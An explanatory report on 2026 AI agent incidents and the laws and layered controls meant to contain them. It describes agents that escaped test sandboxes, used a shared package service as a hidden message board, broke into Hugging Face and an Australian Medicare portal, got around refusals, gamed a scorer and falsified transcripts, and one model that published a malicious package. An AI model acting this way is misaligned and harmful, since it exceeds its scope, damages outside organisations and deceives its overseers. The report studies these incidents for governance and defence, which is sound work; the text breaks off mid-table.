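The best-documented agent incidents of 2026 happened while AI developers and evaluators were running models themselves, mostly in tests. In each case, agents acted on systems outside their task, so the limits on their scope had either failed or did not exist. How quickly people noticed and how they responded varied widely.

| Incident | Act | Detection | Attribution | Notification |
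|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | About 13 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July, by OpenAI | 20 July to Hugging Face, 21 July to the public |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | – | – | Public on 30 July |
| Google model reaches three companies' systems | May | – | – | Public by September |
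| Agents in a UK AI Security Institute test act on the live internet | – | – | – | Public by August |

(A dash marks a date missing from the accounts cited below.)

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces the attack to ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known software flaw. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from a shared internal service.

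Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since there are 198 that no model has ever solved. Stuck agents looked for other ways to get a passing score, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in the package service. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

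The agents reached the internet on 8 July. Two days later, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that had been left in public, and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, agents got Hugging Face's systems to disclose internal information, and by that afternoon they were running their own commands there. They got from a single data-processing program to administrative control across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

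The accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for the answers to their tasks, and the Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) also calls the intrusion an attempt to cheat. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them, a check OpenAI had never set up.

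No person assigned any of this work. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. A signed delegation chain records authority that starts with a person, so it would not have helped with these assignments, which started with an agent. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in to help the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* also mentions one that judged the activity malicious and declined.

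### The warnings before and after the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs before the breach and failed to act on others.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the package service |
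| 27 June | A security tool reported agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrative control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it, then resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unidentified agents | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
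| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual activity by internal accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

The decision on 27 June bears on the dispute over identity because the layer that failed was human judgement, and better records of who was acting would not have fixed that. Monitoring had worked, and attribution had worked at least as far as identifying the test responsible. The responders also knew that the test's agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test. A test of hacking skill is bound to set off some security alarms, which may be why the activity seemed tolerable.

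The leaders of the July response also hadn't heard what staff learned about the message board in June when testing resumed. The agents had a new board within three days of the rebuild.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but this is the company's own assessment of its monitor, made after the event. Even if it is right, an alert on 10 July would have helped only if staff had responded differently than they did in June. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for severe alarms makes pausing the default, which addresses the weakness in staff response more directly than a better detector would.

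Responders were also slow to stop the tests on 19 July. The alarm came at 12:03 UTC, and they began halting the tests at 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from a store that held credentials for OpenAI's security tools. If staff had stopped the tests within an hour of the alarm, the agents would not have read those secrets.

Shutting down the research model took longer still. OpenAI reported that all work involving that family of models had been shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Even the developer lacked a complete list of what was running, and an organisation can only stop the agents it knows it has.

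### What happened to the logs

The audit logs mostly survived, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, making it look as if a tool had returned something it had not. The cases they found were small, obvious trials. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, and the investigators saw no sign that they were trying to fool people.

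OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors, which seems to contradict this. Both claims could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither report says they do. Either way, the agents had escaped their containers and replaced part of the software that carried out their tool calls, so keeping a log outside an agent's reach protects it only while the agent stays contained.

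Hugging Face's logs worked well. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorted security signals helped flag the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked real attack commands, so it used an open model on its own computers. Alerting seems to have been a weak point, since the attack ran over a weekend and the company afterwards changed its system to page someone within minutes on any day.

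### Would earlier attribution have helped?

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew which model was behind it or who was running the agents. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. As Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible because Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

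So attribution came a week after the attack had ended, and the effect of having it sooner depends on how much sooner:

- **On 16 July**, it would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out. It would probably have prevented the events of 19 July, when agents running on a different model found keys left behind by the earlier ones and regained administrative control of the package service. It would also have told Hugging Face four days earlier that it was dealing with a runaway test and not a criminal.
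- **On the morning of 11 July**, it could have made a large difference. About eleven and a half hours passed between the first disclosure of Hugging Face's internal information and the first command the agents ran there. A phone call to OpenAI in that time might have ended the attack at its source. But Hugging Face would have had to detect the intrusion first, and the agents were using real users' credentials, which pointed to the wrong people.
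- **On 27 June**, OpenAI already had the attribution that mattered, and let the test run.

An agent identifier of the kind Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed would have helped Hugging Face only if it had stayed attached to the agents' requests. OpenAI could have added one where approved traffic leaves its network, but these agents had found another way out.

Separate credentials would have helped more inside OpenAI. Many agents shared one credential for the package service, so responders could not use it to cut off only the agents on the message board. Separate credentials might have made a partial stop in June more attractive than the all-or-nothing choice the staff faced. They would not have prevented the July attack on their own, since the agents managed without the shared credential after the rebuild.

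### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, most of the delay came before anyone noticed anything wrong. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government documents released on 23 November, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It gained access between about 4 and 5 a.m. local time on 19 June (18 June UTC).

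The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal refused some of the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the refusals. Nothing counted the refusals, so they had no lasting effect. A monitor at OpenAI or on the portal that raised an alarm after repeated refusals might have caught the agent before it succeeded.

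Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government detected the breach of the government's health portal as it happened. OpenAI discovered it only when it reviewed billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had documented it by 12 August. Its records were good enough to show what the agent had done eight weeks earlier, so the audit layer worked. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its own systems had missed the intrusion.

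OpenAI then waited four more weeks to tell anyone. It said it had been validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 10 September, it emailed a mailbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff saw the email about 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard.

| Stage | Time taken |
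|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | About 55 days |
| From that record to the email | About 29 days |
| From the email to someone reading it | About 1.5 days |

Attribution inside OpenAI did not help Services Australia during those 29 days, and the portal's weakness stayed open to anyone else who found it. None of the five layers covers telling outsiders, because all of them concern what an operator does with its own agent. An organisation that runs agents therefore also needs a rule, written before any incident, on when to tell outsiders and whom to contact.

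OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted much of this at a parliamentary hearing. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had learned that it is better to inform people early with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

The official account also changed. In September, the deputy prime minister described the agents' visits to three other government sites as normal. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

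### Breaches during other tests

Anthropic's agents also broke into real organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed three breaches on 30 July, the earliest from April. The first layer to fail was scope, because Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. At least three months passed between the first breach and the disclosure, which suggests that monitoring was weak, slow or absent. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

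There is much less evidence about Google. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item about the Medicare case, mentions that a Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest breach was in April. The item does not report how Google noticed or what it did next, so the case shows little beyond another failure to confine a test.

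Of these cases, only the UK AI Security Institute's test has a published count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs (about 8% of runs). With so few runs, the true rate for that challenge could plausibly be between about 4% and 15%. Scope was the missing layer, because the test environment let the agents reach the internet.

One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but an outside maintainer rejected it. The project required approval for changes, a safeguard the institute had not set up. Anthropic's model faced no such requirement. Its package went to PyPI, a public index for Python software where anyone can publish without prior approval, and other people's systems ran it. The two cases differ in other ways, but they fit the argument for requiring approval before an action that is hard to undo and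 affects outsiders.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

Most of these agents were working under unusual conditions. OpenAI had removed safeguards for ExploitGym and set tasks that may have had no solution. In preliminary experiments after the attack, the company found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The incidents may therefore exaggerate the risk from agents in ordinary use. The Medicare case is some evidence against this, because that agent was doing research rather than a hacking test, although it also lacked the usual safeguards. The PocketOS deletion and the gym cancellation happened in ordinary use, but the evidence for the deletion is largely the chief executive's account, and the evidence for the cancellation is a single news report.

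Developers also supplied most of the facts. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation, apart from free use of its models. But OpenAI set the dates, had to agree to the questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the account of what staff decided on 27 June comes from OpenAI alone. The investigators' remit did not include whether the safeguards had been effective. One reader on LessWrong, a forum where the report also appeared, wanted investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, while METR itself says a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

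Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The investigators caught these agents making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents they were studying. They did not notice the agents lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed it.

The published cases are also a poor sample. Companies have little reason to announce that a permission check refused a request or that a clerk turned down a payment, so the record contains many more failures than successes. It also leaves out many failures. By the time of the Australian hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, but only a few of those incidents are public. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search its old records for more.

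## What do laws and official guidance require of each layer?

Most official rules for AI agents are still voluntary. The EU AI Act is binding, but its duties on logging, stopping and human oversight cover only systems it classes as high-risk, and they do not start until December 2027. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies is advisory. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* and the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) are also advisory. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down.

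| | EU AI Act | Five Eyes guidance | Singapore Consensus companion report | IMDA framework | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding for high-risk systems | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Bill, not law |
| When it applies | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Since May 2026 | Since July 2026 | Since January 2026, revised in May | Rules due within 90 days of enactment |
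| Identity and audit | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | A cryptographic identity for each agent, a registry and full logs | Traceable identity; auditability | A unique identity tied to someone accountable | Incident reports within 15 days |
| Scope | Use within the provider's instructions | Least privilege; low-risk tasks only | Least privilege | Least privilege; no more access than the user has | None |
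| Monitoring | Deployers monitor the system | Continuous, including internal processes | Runtime assurance | Continuous after deployment | None required directly |
| Revocation and kill switches | A way to halt the system; a duty to suspend risky use | Interruption during a task; rollback | Interruptibility | A way to take agents offline | Ability to cut off users and shut down the system |
| Human review | People who can override the system | Approval before high-impact actions | Human oversight | Approval at checkpoints, with audits of the approvals | None |

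The Berkeley Profile and NIST's project on agent identity are also voluntary. Scope, the layer that failed most often in the 2026 incidents, has the weakest legal support. The companion report finds that guidance from Singapore, the United States and China agrees on least privilege, but that no regulation yet enforces it.

### Which agents count as high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act classifies a system by its use, so an agent is not high-risk merely because it acts on its own. It can be high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists as sensitive, such as recruitment, exam marking, consumer credit or the safety of critical infrastructure.

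| Agent | Probably high-risk? | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Pays suppliers' invoices | No | – |
| Books gym classes | No | – |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes, because of the listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Yes, because of the listed use | 2 December 2027 |
| Controls a safety function in a lift | Yes, because of the product | 2 August 2028 |

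The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed both dates the Act originally set. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that this law had entered into force.

Even among listed uses, the Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory work from high-risk status, unless the system profiles people. An agent that sorts job applications by date might be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants would not be.

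The invoice agent could also become high-risk if the company used it to score how well each clerk reviews payments, because the list covers AI that evaluates workers.

### Logging, stopping and oversight under the Act

The Act gives some duties to the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on one, and others to the deployer, which uses the system. If the invoice company builds an agent to rank job applicants and uses it to hire its own staff, the company is both provider and deployer.

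Article 12 requires the company, as the provider, to make the agent record events automatically throughout its life. These logs should help people identify risks and check how the system performs in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other systems, it does not specifically require a log to name the agent instance, show the delegation chain or reveal tampering. The company might therefore comply and still be unable to tell which of five copies of the agent rejected an applicant.

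Article 13, on transparency, requires information that helps a deployer understand and use the system, but it does not require an identifier for each running agent. The companion report reads the article generously in treating it as a basis for agent identity.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the company to design the agent so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. A rejection is easy to reverse before the applicant hears about it, so the company might hold each one until a recruiter has read the application. The article does not set a time limit for the stop or mention sub-agents.

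As the deployer, the company has further duties under Article 26:

- It has to use the agent according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works.
- It has to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter whose manager punishes every delay may lack that authority in practice.
- If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it has to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.
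- It has to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

The last duty limits how far the company can protect privacy by deleting records early. It could still delete extra monitoring data after 30 days, but not the logs that the Act requires. Article 86 can also give a rejected applicant the right to a meaningful explanation of the decision. Even complete logs may not provide one, because they can record that the agent gave someone 41 points out of 100 without explaining why.

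### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance applies to far more agents than the EU's high-risk rules, and its central advice is stricter. The six agencies behind it come from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs to be done at all. For example, the invoice company could pay a fixed monthly rent by standing order, which an email cannot redirect.

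The agencies do not define "low-risk", but they recommend classifying each action by its likely impact and whether someone can reverse it. By that test, matching an invoice to a purchase order is low-risk, but sending €50,000 by instant transfer is not. A cautious company would let the agent prepare large payments but have a clerk release them.

The guidance also explains how to approve high-stakes actions, which seems odd if agents should never do high-stakes work. One reason it gives is that an agent approved for simple tasks might otherwise move on to riskier ones by itself. Several of its recommendations address this directly:

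- The people who design or operate the system decide when an action needs approval. The agent does not.
- Agents cannot change their own privileges.
- The organisation regularly compares its registry with the agents that are actually running, and refuses any agent or key that is not in the registry.
- A request to delete logs waits until a person has reviewed it. This would have stopped the patching agent in the agencies' own example from deleting the firewall logs.

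The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents may offer little protection if they all run the same model, since the same misleading email could fool them all.

IMDA is more permissive. It asks organisations to weigh an agent's risks against its benefits, limit the risks, and then decide whether what remains is tolerable. The severity of a mistake depends on factors such as whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether its actions are reversible. The likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, its exposure to outside systems and the complexity of its task. The invoice agent's task is simple and repetitive, but it reads emails from strangers and sends money. IMDA's framework would still let the company use it with tight limits,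 whereas the Five Eyes advice would probably rule out letting it pay large sums unaided.

The two documents differ less on dangerous systems. IMDA's case study of OpenClaw, the program behind the gym booking, advises against running it unmodified where it could handle sensitive data or financial transactions. It also recommends using several agents with narrow roles instead of a single "all-powerful" agent.

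The law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a best-practice guide. Ignoring it is not in itself illegal. However, a customer could make parts of it binding by writing them into a contract, and IMDA recommends using contracts to settle who is responsible for security and data protection.

### Ten principles and who carries them out

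The Singapore Consensus companion report divides the work more finely than the five layers:

| Principle | What it requires | Closest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Permissions that fit the current task and change with it | Scope |
| Traceable identity | An identifier and credentials that show which agent acted and for whom | Identity and audit |
| Auditability | Records from which people can reconstruct and verify actions | Identity and audit |
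| Validated deployment | Tests suited to the agent's autonomy and setting before release | – |
| Adversarial resilience | The ability to withstand, detect and recover from attacks | Several |
| Multi-agent stability | Limits on how failures spread between agents | Several |
| Runtime assurance | Checks that the agent still behaves as it did when tested | Monitoring |
| Interruptibility | The ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent | Revocation and kill switches |
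| Legibility | Explanations of the agent's decisions that people can understand | Several |
| Human oversight | Human decisions at defined points, according to risk | Human review |

Separating identity from auditability is useful because an organisation can have one without the other. For example, the invoice company might give every agent its own certificate but log only successful payments.

Besides watching for harmful actions, runtime assurance also covers changes to an agent's memory. An agent that keeps memory between sessions can change after it passes its tests, for example by storing a false note about a supplier's account. The report recommends checking new information before the agent stores it, and keeping earlier copies of the memory so that someone can restore them.

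The report also assigns tasks to different companies. For traceable identity, the model's developer announces major changes to the model, the agent's developer builds the system that issues credentials, and the deployer manages those credentials. The cloud provider ties them to the place where the agent runs, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere. Because no single company controls all of these steps, the invoice company may not know that it needs to repeat its tests if it rents its agent and the supplier changes the model without saying so.

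More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the Singapore Consensus, so its principles have broad expert support. But the companion report describes its findings as exploratory. It does not cover how to retire an agent safely, including ending its sub-agents and revoking its credentials. It also leaves out agents that work as engineered while pursuing misaligned goals.

### A law about shutting systems down

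The AI Kill Switch Act concentrates on one layer, the kill switch. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' official record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. It has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

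The text that Lieu published, dated 13 July, covers only very large developers. A company would have to meet three conditions:

1. It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million.
2. It makes that technology available to others.
3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

The invoice company would not qualify, even if its agent ran on such a model. The supplier of the model might.

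The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to require covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider milder steps for credible risks, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary could order a company to act after certain incidents, including unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a shutdown, and loss of control. Loss of control means that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

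TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face breach in support of the bill. Yet the bill excludes incidents within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack grew out of a structured test. OpenAI could argue that the breach was still part of the test, but a court might decide that the agents had left the test once they broke into another company's systems. If Congress wants the law to cover such cases, it should write that into the bill.

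The Medicare breach fits the definition better, because that agent was doing research. The bill would require the company to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. OpenAI took about twice that long to email the Australian authorities after documenting the breach. But the report would go to the US Secretary of Homeland Security, and the bill does not require the company to tell the organisation whose system the agent entered.

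The main objection to this approach is that it favours stopping agents over preventing harm. The bill does not require narrow permissions, separate credentials or approval before dangerous actions. A company could meet the shutdown requirement while its agents shared one password and had access to the whole internet. By the time anyone used the switch, the agents might already have copied a customer database.

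Supporters can reply that the bill fills a gap. According to a statement published by Congressman Ted Lieu's office, no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. OpenAI discovered another version of its research model six days after supposedly shutting the model down, which shows why that ability needs testing. The milder steps could also prevent some harm if the Secretary required companies to use them as soon as they had evidence of a credible risk. Even so, a shutdown law could complement but not replace limits on what agents can do.

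Shutting down a widely used model would also affect customers who had done nothing wrong, and TechRepublic notes that this raises concerns about business continuity. If the supplier's model went offline, the invoice agent would stop. The bill would require the supplier to notify its users where practicable, but the company would still need another model or enough clerks to pay the urgent invoices.

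### Auditing a company

Illinois's audit requirement for large AI developers covers the whole company. Auditors check whether the developer has the safety procedures it claims and whether its staff follow them. The evidence might include test results, incident reports and interviews. An agent's audit log, which records what one agent did, is at most part of that evidence.

The difference matters in a case like OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let the ExploitGym test continue. The agents' logs could show them scanning the network, but not who was on call, what that person knew about the message board, or whether a written rule required a pause. A company auditor could ask about all three, but one who visits once a year and reads a sample of records could easily miss a single payment to the wrong account.

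### How far practice meets these expectations

Many of the recommended controls already exist in products, including several described in the companion report. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, starts with network access switched off. Tencent Cloud can run each agent session in its own virtual machine and erase the agent's memory when the session ends. Most of this information comes from the vendors, and it does not show how many customers use the controls.

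*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 deployed agents using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found that most developers share little about safety and evaluations. Developers may have controls they don't describe, but customers can't easily check for them.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Otsuka et al.) also points to gaps in particular layers, with figures on shared API keys and the shortage of recovery plans.

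The case studies in IMDA's framework show what a more careful organisation can do. Dayos, a company that sells an agent platform, uses its own agent to handle internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. By its own account:

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
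| 60% | Resetting a password | Complete the task after the user confirms, with a sample audited every two weeks |
| 30% | Diagnosing a failed connection | Propose a repair that an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changing security settings | Nothing |

These figures come from a vendor, and the case study gives no error rate. Resetting a password may not always be harmless, since an attacker who gets one reset can take over the account. The user's confirmation is useful only if the agent has checked who the user is.

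Larger companies in the framework also tightly restrict their agents. OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses agents to draft reports on the source of a client's wealth, but people make the decisions. The drug company MSD grades its agents by autonomy and enables the higher levels only once software can enforce its policies while the agents run. By default, it also confines agents built into outside vendors' products to those products. IMDA collected these examples to show good practice, so they are probably better than what most companies do.

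An organisation can test its own practice more directly. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions work, and later tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long each review takes. The invoice company could ask a test copy of its agent to change a supplier's bank details. If the change goes through, the restrictions have failed to enforce the company's written policy.

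## How do the layers work together, and which should come first?

Asking a test agent to make a forbidden change shows whether its scope blocks the change. But the layers depend on one another, so a layer that passed its own test can still fail because of a gap in another.

### What each layer needs from the others

| Layer | What it needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A separate identity for each agent | The log shows an action but not which agent took it |
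| Scope | A person who decides what the agent is for, and an identity to attach the limits to | Several agents share one broad set of permissions |
| Monitoring | A stated scope to compare behaviour with | The monitor can report what is unusual but not what is forbidden |
| Revoking one agent's access | A credential that no other agent uses | Cancelling the key stops every agent that shares it |
| Stopping an agent | An alert, and someone with authority to act on it | Nobody knows about the problem, or nobody on duty may act |
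| Human review | A reliable record of what the agent has done | The reviewer has to trust the agent's own account |

The authority to stop an agent is easy to overlook because it isn't a technical matter. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has that authority when the agent comes inside business software. A company that rents its invoice agent should settle this in the contract.

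A strong layer can't make up for a missing one. Identity and audit don't stop a harmful action. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards, checks on actions can't fully undo the damage if an attacker has corrupted the information an agent reads.

Some attacks have only one effective control. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model requests for documents that the user isn't allowed to see. In their model, which uses assumed detection rates, all of these requests get past the language model and the text filters, but access control on the documents cuts the share that succeed to 2%. A company could therefore add more text filters without becoming any safer against this attack.

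All the layers can also miss an agent that nobody has registered. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that identity checks, permission checks and logs start working when an agent presents itself, but an agent running on a copied key may never do so. They suggest comparing the agents found in the company's code, its running systems and its list of issued credentials. A working credential that matches nothing in the code deserves urgent attention.

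### Why independence matters

Safety engineers often picture layers of protection as slices of Swiss cheese. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that an accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. This is more likely when the layers tend to have the same weaknesses.

Suppose a permission check misses 10% of harmful actions, a monitor misses 20% and a reviewer misses 30%. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is:

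0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%

Independence here means that the monitor still misses only 20% of the actions that the permission check missed. Now suppose that one shared fault disables all three layers in 2% of cases:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.006 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%

The total is more than four times as high, and the shared fault accounts for over three-quarters of it. Improving the individual layers therefore helps less than making the shared fault rarer:

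| Change | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Halve the miss rate of all three layers | 2.1% |
| Add a fourth layer that misses 20% and has the same shared fault | 2.1% |
| Halve the chance of the shared fault | 1.6% |

Layers can fail together even when different people build them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had programmers write separate versions of the same software. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard problems. A later study repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents and again found substantial overlap in their failures.

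*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the effect on checks for agents' actions. The test used 560 actions that a system should block, 174 fixed rules, and several language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Joint misses if independent | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (miss 13.4%) and one model (misses 10.5%) | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models (each misses 10.5%) | 1.1% | 5.2% |

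Yang converts such results into an effective number of layers. For two checks with the same miss rate, the formula is:

effective layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(miss rate of each check)

For the two models, this gives ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3, so the second model adds only about a third of a layer. The rules and one model together count as about two layers. Using a model from another developer did not clearly help.

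But fixed rules are not always a good second layer. They missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set about cloud systems, which the rules had not been written to cover. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rules' overall miss rate fell by a fifth, but they caught nothing that three models together had missed. A company adding a check should therefore measure how many more harmful actions its whole system stops, not just how well the check does alone. Yang's test had no attackers who adapted to the checks and no human reviewers, so it does not show how independent a clerk would be.

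### Shared faults to look for

| Shared fault | Layers it can disable | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| One credential store | Identity, scope and revocation | Keep the keys for logs and stop controls in a second store |
| One administrator | All five | Require a second person for changes to limits, alarms and logs |
| The same model as agent and monitor | Monitoring, and review if clerks rely on the monitor's summaries | Add fixed rules and show clerks the original records |
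| An agent that can edit its own policy | Scope, monitoring and approval | Store the policy where the agent's credential cannot change it |
| One supplier record that every check consults | Scope, monitoring and approval | Confirm new accounts through a separate source, such as a known phone number |

The July attack on Hugging Face showed the danger of the first fault. Agents read secrets from a store that also held credentials for OpenAI's security tools. One lesson in OpenAI's technical report is that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

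When the same model is used as both agent and monitor, the monitor shares the agent's blind spots and is also biased in the agent's favour. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models acting as monitors rate an action more favourably when they recognise it as their own. Even without this bias, copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found this when several copies had to judge a teammate in the card game Hanabi. Choosing a different model may not help enough, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, which are the ones a company would want as monitors.

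*Law at the Speed of AI* recommends separating safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organisations. Yang's results suggest starting with different mechanisms. For the invoice agent, a model-based monitor is better combined with a bank's fixed payment limit than with a second model. The limit also brings in a separate organisation, the bank.

### One failure in the invoice agent

Suppose a fraudster takes control of the invoice agent at the start of the day and redirects every payment to a new payee. The agent still makes 250 payments an hour, averaging €1,000 each.

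| Controls in place | Calculation | Money exposed |
|---|---|---|
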